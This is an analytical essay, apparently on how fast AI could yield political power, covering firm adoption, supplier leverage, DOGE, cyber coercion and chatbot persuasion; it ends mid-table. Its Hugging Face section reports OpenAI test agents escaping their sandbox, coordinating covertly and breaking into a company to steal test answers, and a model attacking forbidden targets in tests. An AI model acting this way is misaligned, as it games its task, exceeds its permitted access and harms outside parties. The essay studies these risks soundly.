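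Binder treats slow adoption as a minor issue because a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a forecast of the economy over decades, but a few years could be all the time people have to stop a seizure of power.

### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as a rival that started from the same size. With the same lead, it produces less than twice as much if doubling takes 2.2 years, and 16 times as much if doubling takes six months.

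Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and American factories about 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If both countries' installations doubled every year from those figures, the United States would need a head start of more than three years to match China. A country could therefore reach human-level AI first and still have a smaller robot industry than its rival.

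A lead is also worth less at the beginning. In Binder's transition, electricity generation takes four years to double. If it grows steadily, a country two years ahead generates only about 1.4 times as much as its rival after two years, and twice as much after six. Its advantage in robots could be much larger early on, because robot production starts near zero and the follower might have almost none.

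According to one episode of Forethought's podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a leader with twice a rival's GDP could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War with a lead of the same size. But the leader would have to turn its extra output into research and then into weapons, and each step takes time that the rival can also use.

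Automation could also give rulers an advantage over their own citizens. Governments have long needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this need has helped keep rulers accountable. A ruler with an automated economy would need neither, and could ignore the public much as some oil-rich governments already do. Machines would first have to produce most of the state's income, which would take at least several years even on Binder's estimates. A ruler who only wants robots to police a capital could start much earlier, with the output of a few converted factories.

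## How quickly do firms and government offices put AI to work?

Factories have to build robots before anyone can use them, but an office worker can open an AI program on a computer the firm already owns. Yet only about one American firm in five reports using AI, and few surveys find much effect on profits or productivity. The company that supplies an organization's software, or the officials who control its databases, can gain power over it before AI has much effect on its profits or productivity.

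### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes grew from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share rose to 17.3%, mostly because of the new wording.

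Growth since then has been modest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% between December and early May. TechInformed cites a government paper that puts it at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted six months earlier.

Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. The 32% in the table comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data.

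| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, each firm counting equally | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who use it at work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |

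About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. Big firms adopt AI first, so an AI supplier can reach a large part of the workforce through a few contracts. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate payments company, who probably aren't typical.

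Use is often shallow. Among firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. A New York Fed study found that 46% of small businesses use AI and that about half of those have built it into their processes at least partly, according to TechRadar's *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years.

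The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten worked at organizations that regularly use AI, a much larger share than in the Census Bureau's sample. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

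### More code, few more products

Software companies have gone further than anyone else in using AI, and researchers can follow their work step by step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound.

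The company reached the target in the tenth month, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer as in early 2025. After removing company-wide trends, the researchers credit AI with a 1.46-fold increase. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first adopted the tools and kept growing with use. The average gain was 44% in code begun since 2022 and 12% in older code, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

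Reviewers took on the extra work, and their load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo more of their changes afterwards, which is some reassurance about quality, though that measure would miss faults that take time to appear.

A pull request is only an early step toward a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that the full set of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of finished releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in online stores, but the total use of new apps didn't increase in any of the four stores they examined.

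They think human work at the later stages holds output back, and estimate how poorly AI output substitutes for it. Their elasticity of substitution, 0.25, means that the two work almost like the left and right shoes of a pair. A simplified version of their model has one stage of AI work, A, and one of human work, H, with equal weights:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output Y is 1. Doubling the AI's work raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Adding more AI work can't raise the gain above 26% unless the human stage also speeds up. To raise output further, a firm has to change how it reviews, approves and sells its work, or hand those stages to AI as well.

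### Electric motors and the dispute over diffusion

Factory owners faced the same problem with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to each machine. Machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, often on several floors, and the shaft turned all day even if only a few of them were running.

Many factories that adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. Owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to delay rebuilding. Paul David, whose study Kapoor and Narayanan rely on, found that electric motors supplied less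 than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply about half until around 1920, after which manufacturing productivity surged.

AI helped much less with the software company's older code, just as electricity helped less in old factories. But rewriting a program or an approval procedure takes less time than putting up a new building, so electricity's delay of nearly 40 years is a poor forecast for AI.

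People disagree about how much weight the precedent deserves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out the two positions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked. People who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They also expect much more capable systems to solve their own deployment problems, and anyone who waits to lose ground to competitors. Those who expect slow diffusion, including Kapoor and Narayanan, answer that regulation, liability and public opposition will still hold adoption back, and that sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply an economy relies on a technology.

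The RAND researchers call the evidence mixed and doubt that more of it will settle the question soon. In the early part of what economists call the productivity J-curve, firms pay to reorganize and see little gain. Flat statistics are therefore as consistent with an early J-curve as with a technology that is slow to have an effect. People who expect rapid diffusion add that data on today's tools are a poor guide to systems that can install themselves. That may be right, but no evidence available now could count against it.

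The review also describes how slow diffusion could weaken the argument from delay. If capabilities grow quickly inside laboratories but diffusion stays slow, outsiders will see few economic effects and may not realize how capable the laboratories' AI has become. Slow diffusion would then lengthen both the time it takes to gain control and the time others need to notice.

### Dependence on a supplier

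As soon as a factory owner scrapped the steam engine, the power company could stop the factory by cutting off its electricity, years before redesigning the factory raised its productivity. AI suppliers can gain similar leverage over customers whose productivity has barely changed, because they can withdraw the service, raise its price or change how it works.

Programmers show how early dependence on AI can begin. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 in which experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Many developers refused to take part in a follow-up if they had to do some of the work without AI. METR (2026) thinks the tools probably speed developers up by now, but the refusals made the effect hard to measure.

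In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of small firms using AI thought that limiting access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Chamber lobbies against regulation, so it has an interest in that answer.

Suppliers have already restricted customers' access to AI models. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding startup Windsurf's access to Claude models, amid reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had received less than five days' notice. Windsurf then steered users towards a Google model and stayed in business.

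A supplier that threatens to cut off service can demand more from a customer that needs longer to switch. If an outage costs a firm $100,000 a day and a replacement takes 60 days to install, the firm would lose less by accepting any demand that costs it under $6 million. If a replacement takes two days, that figure falls to $200,000. The company that He and colleagues studied switched coding tools, from Cursor to Claude Code, over about seven months. It ran both for most of that time, and an abrupt cut-off would have been harder.

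Altering a service is harder to detect than withdrawing it. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of that company's pull requests, and a human reviewer had left a written comment on only about a fifth of all pull requests. A supplier that tried to slip something into the code would face little human review, although there is no sign that any supplier has tried. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding tools. Building it themselves makes them depend less on many software vendors and more on a few AI companies.

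Such leverage is much weaker than political control. A supplier could force a customer to pay more, but each threat would drive other customers to competitors, and a government could order the supplier to restore service. The leverage matters most where the customer has no replacement ready and runs something the public can't do without.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

Government offices can change much faster than firms when the person giving the orders already has authority over them. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by renaming a White House technology office. Elon Musk led it in practice. The order required agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

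DOGE staff were inside the government's personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management, from the first day. On January 28 the agency emailed about two million federal employees, offering to pay them until September if they resigned, and about 75,000 had accepted by mid-February. By the end of January DOGE staff also had access to the Treasury systems that pay out more than $5 trillion a year. The senior career official there, David Lebryk, left after resisting. In February DOGE staff gained access to Social Security's records. Unions, states and others sued, and judges blocked much of the access, often only temporarily.

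| System | Access began | First order against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | Late January 2025 | February 8 | The judge began letting trained staff back in from April |
| Personnel records | January 20 | February 24 | An appeals court suspended a follow-up order on April 7; a New York judge ruled against the agency on June 9 |
| Social Security records | February | March 20 | The Supreme Court let access resume on June 6 |

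The Treasury order came about a week after the access did, which is very fast for a court, but courts acted too late in other cases. On March 18 a federal judge found that DOGE's part in dismantling the foreign aid agency USAID had probably violated the Constitution. The usable delay was negative, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced eight days earlier that 83% of the agency's programs were being cancelled. An appeals court suspended the judge's ruling before the end of the month.

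AI had little to do with how DOGE gained access to federal agencies. DOGE staff relied on a presidential order and administrator accounts, and officials who objected left or lost their posts. DOGE used AI later, mostly to look for things to cut. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff had run sensitive Education Department data through AI software. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer used a language model to pick out contracts to cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found that the program read only the opening pages of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. The engineer said staff were supposed to check the list before cancelling anything.

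DOGE is therefore good evidence that a small team can take over administrative systems within weeks, but it is not strong evidence that AI makes this possible. With a more reliable model, the same team might have been able to examine far more contracts and staff files with less help from agency employees.

DOGE's defenders argue that it was legal. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who may send people into agencies to carry out his policies. The Privacy Act of 1974 lets an agency share records with its own employees who need them for their work, and the agencies had hired or borrowed the DOGE staff. The defenders add that finding payment fraud requires looking at payments. In August 2025 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to throw out an injunction covering the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Education Department, largely because it thought the challengers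 were unlikely to win.

Critics reply that DOGE's staff were agency employees on paper but answered to Musk's team, and that they never showed why they needed identifiable records on millions of people. The New York judge found that the personnel agency had broken the law and bypassed its own security practices. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told a court about Social Security, admitting that DOGE staff there had shared data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved. The admission supports the critics on safeguards. Most of the rulings concerned what should happen while the cases continued, and left open whether DOGE staff had a right to access the records.

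The courts ruled on a president's use of his own agencies. Nobody at the Treasury would have opened an account for an outsider with the same software but no White House order.

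## Can cyber operations coerce without physical deployment?

Hackers don't need officials to give them access, and they work through computers that the victim already relies on. Hacking therefore skips most of the steps that make it slow to turn AI capability into political control, which is why Aschenbrenner thought superintelligent systems might shut down opposing militaries before those systems were widely deployed.

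The power a hacker gains from a break-in depends on what happens next. People use "cyberattack" for four different outcomes, and claims about each need separate evidence.

| Outcome | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An intruder can read data or run programs on someone else's computers | Computer logs, or stolen data that turn up elsewhere |
| Disruption | A service stops, or its data are lost | How many people lost the service, and for how long |
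| Concessions | The victim gives something up to end or avoid harm | A demand, and a decision the victim would not otherwise have made |
| Control | The intruder keeps directing a system, or the people who depend on it | Orders that people or machines go on obeying after the victim has tried to remove the intruder |

The outcomes don't always come in this order. A criminal gang can break into a company and collect a ransom within two weeks, while a spy agency may keep its access for years and never disrupt anything.

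### What AI systems could do by autumn 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures a model's hacking skill by the longest task it can complete four times out of five. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to do it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year.

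Two models then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably complete only tasks of up to 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken almost two years at February's rate, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Six tasks are too few to establish a new rate, and AISI doesn't know whether the faster progress will continue.

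AISI also simulates attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one 32-step simulation, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it finished a second simulation that no model had solved before. But these networks had no defenders, and AISI gave the models access at the start. AISI warns that the results don't show how the models would perform against real, defended systems.

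OpenAI's safety rules include a danger level called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach it.

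When experts directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is direct evidence for the first way of reaching the level. Attacking a whole organization is harder because the attacker also has to move through its network without the staff noticing.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Other OpenAI models had already done something similar to a real company without being asked. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of AI agents. It had switched off its customer safeguards to see the most the models could do. It had also kept the agents off the internet, but some got out anyway. According to OpenAI (2026), they guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, so they broke in and took them from its database.

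Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend and left more than 17,000 recorded events. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that investigated the breach with METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorized board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

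Hugging Face's AI monitoring tools detected the intrusion early the following week. The company shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the public on July 16, eight days after OpenAI's test began. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

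The agents achieved only one of the four outcomes, access. Nobody made a demand, and Hugging Face's service kept running. The breach partly answers AISI's question about real systems, because Hugging Face had security staff and monitoring, though it is a much easier target than a military network. It also shows how quickly one organization can mount an attack that would otherwise have needed hundreds of skilled people.

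In this case, the usable delay differed by outcome. It was negative for access, because the agents had the answers before Hugging Face expelled them, but positive for lasting control, because the company noticed and responded within days. Identifying the attacker took longer. Hugging Face did not know on July 16 whose models had attacked it, and OpenAI said on July 21 that they were its own.

### Why cyber threats coerce poorly

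Coercion requires the victim to know who the attacker is. A government gives in to a threat when it also understands what the attacker wants, believes the attacker can follow through, expects the harm to be worse than the concession, and trusts that the harm will stop if it complies. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations seldom coerce well on their own but can add to other kinds of power.

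The defense magazine War on the Rocks lists the usual reasons cyber operations are weak tools of coercion. Hacking tends to do limited damage, and its effects are hard to aim at a particular target on a particular day. Demonstrating a cyber weapon can also ruin it, because a victim who has seen the hacker's way in can close it, while tanks on a border remain a threat after everyone has seen them. The magazine adds that coercion often fails whatever the tool, so the weakness shouldn't be blamed on hacking alone.

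Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studied Russian operations in Ukraine, explains in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) why cyber operations usually do limited damage. Hackers have to find a flaw in a system that somebody else designed, exploit it, and gain and keep control until they act, all without the victim noticing. Unlike an army, which can keep fighting after the enemy discovers its plans, a hacking operation usually ends when it is discovered.

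Maschmeyer thinks this forces a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation takes effect. Intensity is how many targets the attack hits and how badly it hurts each one. Control is the hackers' command over the system and over what happens when they interfere with it. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes. Hitting many targets raises the risk that a victim will notice, and precise effects take longer to prepare. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took five years to develop. It then spread far beyond the plant it was meant for, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

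### From Ukraine's power grid to Volt Typhoon

The preparation times for the three attacks on Ukraine come from Maschmeyer, who counts from the start of development.

| Case | Preparation | Damage | Duration | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers lost power | 6 hours | No visible concession |
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes | No visible concession |
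| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | Lost data in Ukraine and at companies worldwide, costing over $10 billion by a US estimate | Days to weeks | Ukraine kept its course; the US imposed sanctions on Russia |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | About 8 days inside the network | The main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast stopped | 5 days | A ransom of about $4.4 million; no political demand |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | At least 5 years of access to some networks | No known disruption | Not applicable | No known concession |

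Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for the Ukrainian attacks. Russia wanted to stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union, yet Ukraine's association agreement with the EU took full effect about two months after NotPetya. NotPetya also spread beyond its makers' control, from Ukrainian accounting software to the Danish shipping company Maersk and to firms in Russia. An even quicker operation, which took three months of work, aimed to sabotage Ukraine's 2014 presidential election. It failed because the hackers missed a security measure, and officials repaired the damage within 20 hours.

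Russia did gain territory in those years, but Maschmeyer finds no evidence that hacking helped. Russia took Crimea with local proxies and soldiers in unmarked uniforms. Since October 2022 it has also bombed Ukraine's power stations, causing far longer and wider blackouts than either hack did, and Ukraine has kept fighting. I think this suggests that even a much better cyberattack on the grid would not have made Ukraine surrender.

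Colonial Pipeline's ransom payment is the clearest example of a concession. A criminal gang locked the company's office computers, and the company shut the pipeline as a precaution and paid almost at once. The threat met all the conditions for coercion. Colonial knew what the gang wanted and how to pay, the ransom was small compared with its losses, and it could expect the gang to unlock its computers, since victims soon stop paying gangs that don't. But the gang's success was brief. It announced within about a week that it was closing down, and the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin a month after the attack.

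A company can pay a $4.4 million ransom in an afternoon, but a government that gave up a province or cancelled an election would have to do so publicly, and its opponents could still appeal to the army and police.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, is the closest case to a cyber threat between great powers. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group had hidden in communications, energy, transport and water networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China publicly denies this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted in a private meeting that the intrusions were connected with American support for Taiwan. If so, China was using its access as coercive leverage, and American companies were by then searching their networks for the intruders. Governments can make concessions quietly, so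 some may be missing from the public record.

### Which parts of the trade-off does AI relax?

Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* (2022) that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer answered in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. AI gives reason to doubt the claim about urgency, because haste hurts hackers mainly by cutting the time they have to study the target and write the attack, and AI models now do both well.

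AI's effect on intensity is harder to judge. AI lets one organization attack many targets at once, but each additional target raises the chance of discovery. It may matter more that AI could let an attacker strike repeatedly. The 2015 blackout took 19 months to prepare and lasted six hours. Keeping the same region dark for 30 days would take 120 such attacks in succession, or 190 years of work for a single team. If a group of AI agents could prepare one attack in a week, 120 groups could prepare them all in the same week. Each attack would still need a way in that the defenders hadn't closed, and after the first few the power company would probably disconnect its controls from the network.

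A large stock of unknown flaws would also make threats more credible. A hacker who demonstrates a way into a power grid loses it, but one who has 50 can use one to show the threat is real and keep the other 49. This would remove one of the main reasons cyber threats coerce poorly, provided the flaws are different enough that fixing one doesn't expose the others. Nobody outside the governments and companies concerned knows whether any attacker has such a stock.

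AI has done least to improve control. Maschmeyer notes that spies can defect and that computer viruses can spread beyond their makers' control, as the Morris worm did in 1988 when a program meant to map the early internet jammed much of it. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents likewise attacked a company that OpenAI had never told them to attack. Better training may help. OpenAI later ran simulated tests that tempted models to do the same thing, with the usual safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the breach, attacked the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none.

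A hacker with perfect control of the software would still have trouble governing anyone. Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating an opponent's decisions, eroding its strength and overthrowing its government. He concludes that cyber operations can only erode an opponent's strength. The main exception would be a force of autonomous weapons, which might obey whoever hacked them.

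Short disruptions are more useful to a group that already has people on the ground. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled satellite modems that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine held out, but its army was large and had been fighting in the east for eight years. Plotters inside a capital might need the army's communications to fail for only one night. A six-hour power cut is too short to coerce a nation, but it might be enough for a coup if the plotters occupy government buildings by morning.

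### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected companies and organizations, including the security company CrowdStrike, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said that some of the flaws the model had found had survived decades of human review. The program gives defenders only a little time, since by May GPT-5.5 had finished AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. Restricting access also means that a few companies know about flaws that remain in everyone else's software.

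After someone finds a flaw in software, its maker has to write a patch (a corrected version) and every user has to install it. Verizon's annual breach report for 2024 covered flaws that the US government knew criminals were exploiting. Organizations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch came out, while mass attacks typically began within five days. The 2025 edition found a median of 32 days for equipment at the edge of a network, such as the devices that let employees log in from home, and only 54% of those flaws were fully fixed. These figures predate the models of 2026, which may since have shortened the time attackers need.

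For a published flaw, the attackers' conversion time is 5 days and the defenders' response time is 55. Noticing the flaw takes no time because the software's maker has announced it. The usable delay, B, is therefore about −50 days, measured to the point when half the repairs are done. An AI that cut the attackers' five days to five hours would reduce B by less than five days, whereas an AI that halved the defenders' 55 days would increase it by more than 27. For publicly known flaws, slow repair is a much larger problem than fast attacks.

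A head start like Project Glasswing does help with unknown flaws. If organizations kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, an eighth would still be open after 165 days. That is close to the lead of about six months that Kapoor and Narayanan thought the top American companies had over their closest Chinese competitors in 2025. Most systems would be safe by then, but the remaining eighth would probably include a lot of old industrial equipment, because operators can't shut down a water plant for every patch.

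Defenders also adopt AI slowly, for many of the same reasons as other organizations and some of their own. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish the victim from a hacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Few water companies have the chips or the staff to do the same.

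OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to block some legitimate security work too. Only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking skills at first, with other defenders to follow. Loosening the safeguards would also help attackers, who can already get past them some of the time. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests.

Governments are even slower. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building a national cyber defense that uses AI, which may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Within about six months, AISI revised its estimate of how fast models' hacking skills were growing and then saw two models exceed the revised estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this kind of mismatch with a thought experiment in which technology advances normally but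 people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some defenses don't depend on AI. Ukrainian engineers ended the 2015 blackout by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because much of their equipment was old enough to have manual controls, which more automated grids may lack.

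## How fast can AI persuasion change political outcomes?

Persuasion, like hacking, works through phones and computers that people already own. It can achieve more than hacking, because a candidate who wins over enough voters takes office lawfully. An elected president can give orders like the one that let DOGE into federal agencies.

In written conversation, AI systems already persuade people better than champion debaters do. But a campaign still has to find voters willing to talk to a chatbot, and most of the effect of one conversation wears off within months.

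### What the experiments found

In most of the experiments, people rate a policy or a candidate from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate the policy or candidate again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation and report the difference in points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the best model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26 points.

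Studies of support for candidates test AI's effect on elections more directly than studies of views on policies. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron 2026) describes experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, published in *Nature*, around three national elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, over 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans probably moved less because they already knew so much about Trump.

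Moving on a 100-point scale is different from changing a vote. Rand said about 1 in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the United States, reported a change in how they intended to vote (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). All respondents knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in about 19,000 conversations. The best-prepared humans were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the ten British policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers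 from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

In the last experiment, after the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

### Many claims, some of them false

The AI systems won largely because they wrote fast. They sent 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive both humans and AI systems were.

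The 2025 study had similar results. Of the eight strategies it tested, the best was to have the models provide facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Giving the models information about the listener, such as age and politics, added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

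Models become less accurate when they rely on facts to persuade. Fact-checking in the 2025 study rated 81% of the models' claims accurate, but when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model asked for ever more claims runs out of true ones. In Lin's experiments, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

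In the 2026 study, people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, so their own judgment offered little protection.

The contest with the debaters favored AI in one respect, because typing more is an advantage in a text conversation between strangers. The researchers didn't test speech or arguments between friends. A chatbot may do worse against a neighbor the voter has trusted for years.

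### How long the effect lasts

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues in the United States, as reported by Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, with GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

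In the third experiment, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation four and a half months later.

If a persuasive effect loses two thirds of its strength in a month, a group trying to swing an election would do best to start shortly before polling day. Starting late also leaves opponents little time to notice.

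### From a conversation to a vote

The number of votes that AI persuasion wins, V, depends on six things:

V = N × e × k × s × r × (1 − c)

N is the number of voters, e is the share the persuader can reach, k is the share of those reached who talk, s is the share of talkers who change their vote, r is the share of those changes that last until polling day, and c is the share that rivals cancel out.

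Suppose a country has 10 million voters, and a campaign shows half of them an online ad inviting them to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report running such an ad on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, which gives a realistic value for k of about 0.9%. The example uses Rand's 1 in 10 for s and one third for r (as in Lin's American experiment), and assumes that rivals cancel half of the gain.

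The last column applies the same arithmetic to a company that owns the country's only popular AI assistant. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

| | Campaign with an ad | Company with an assistant |
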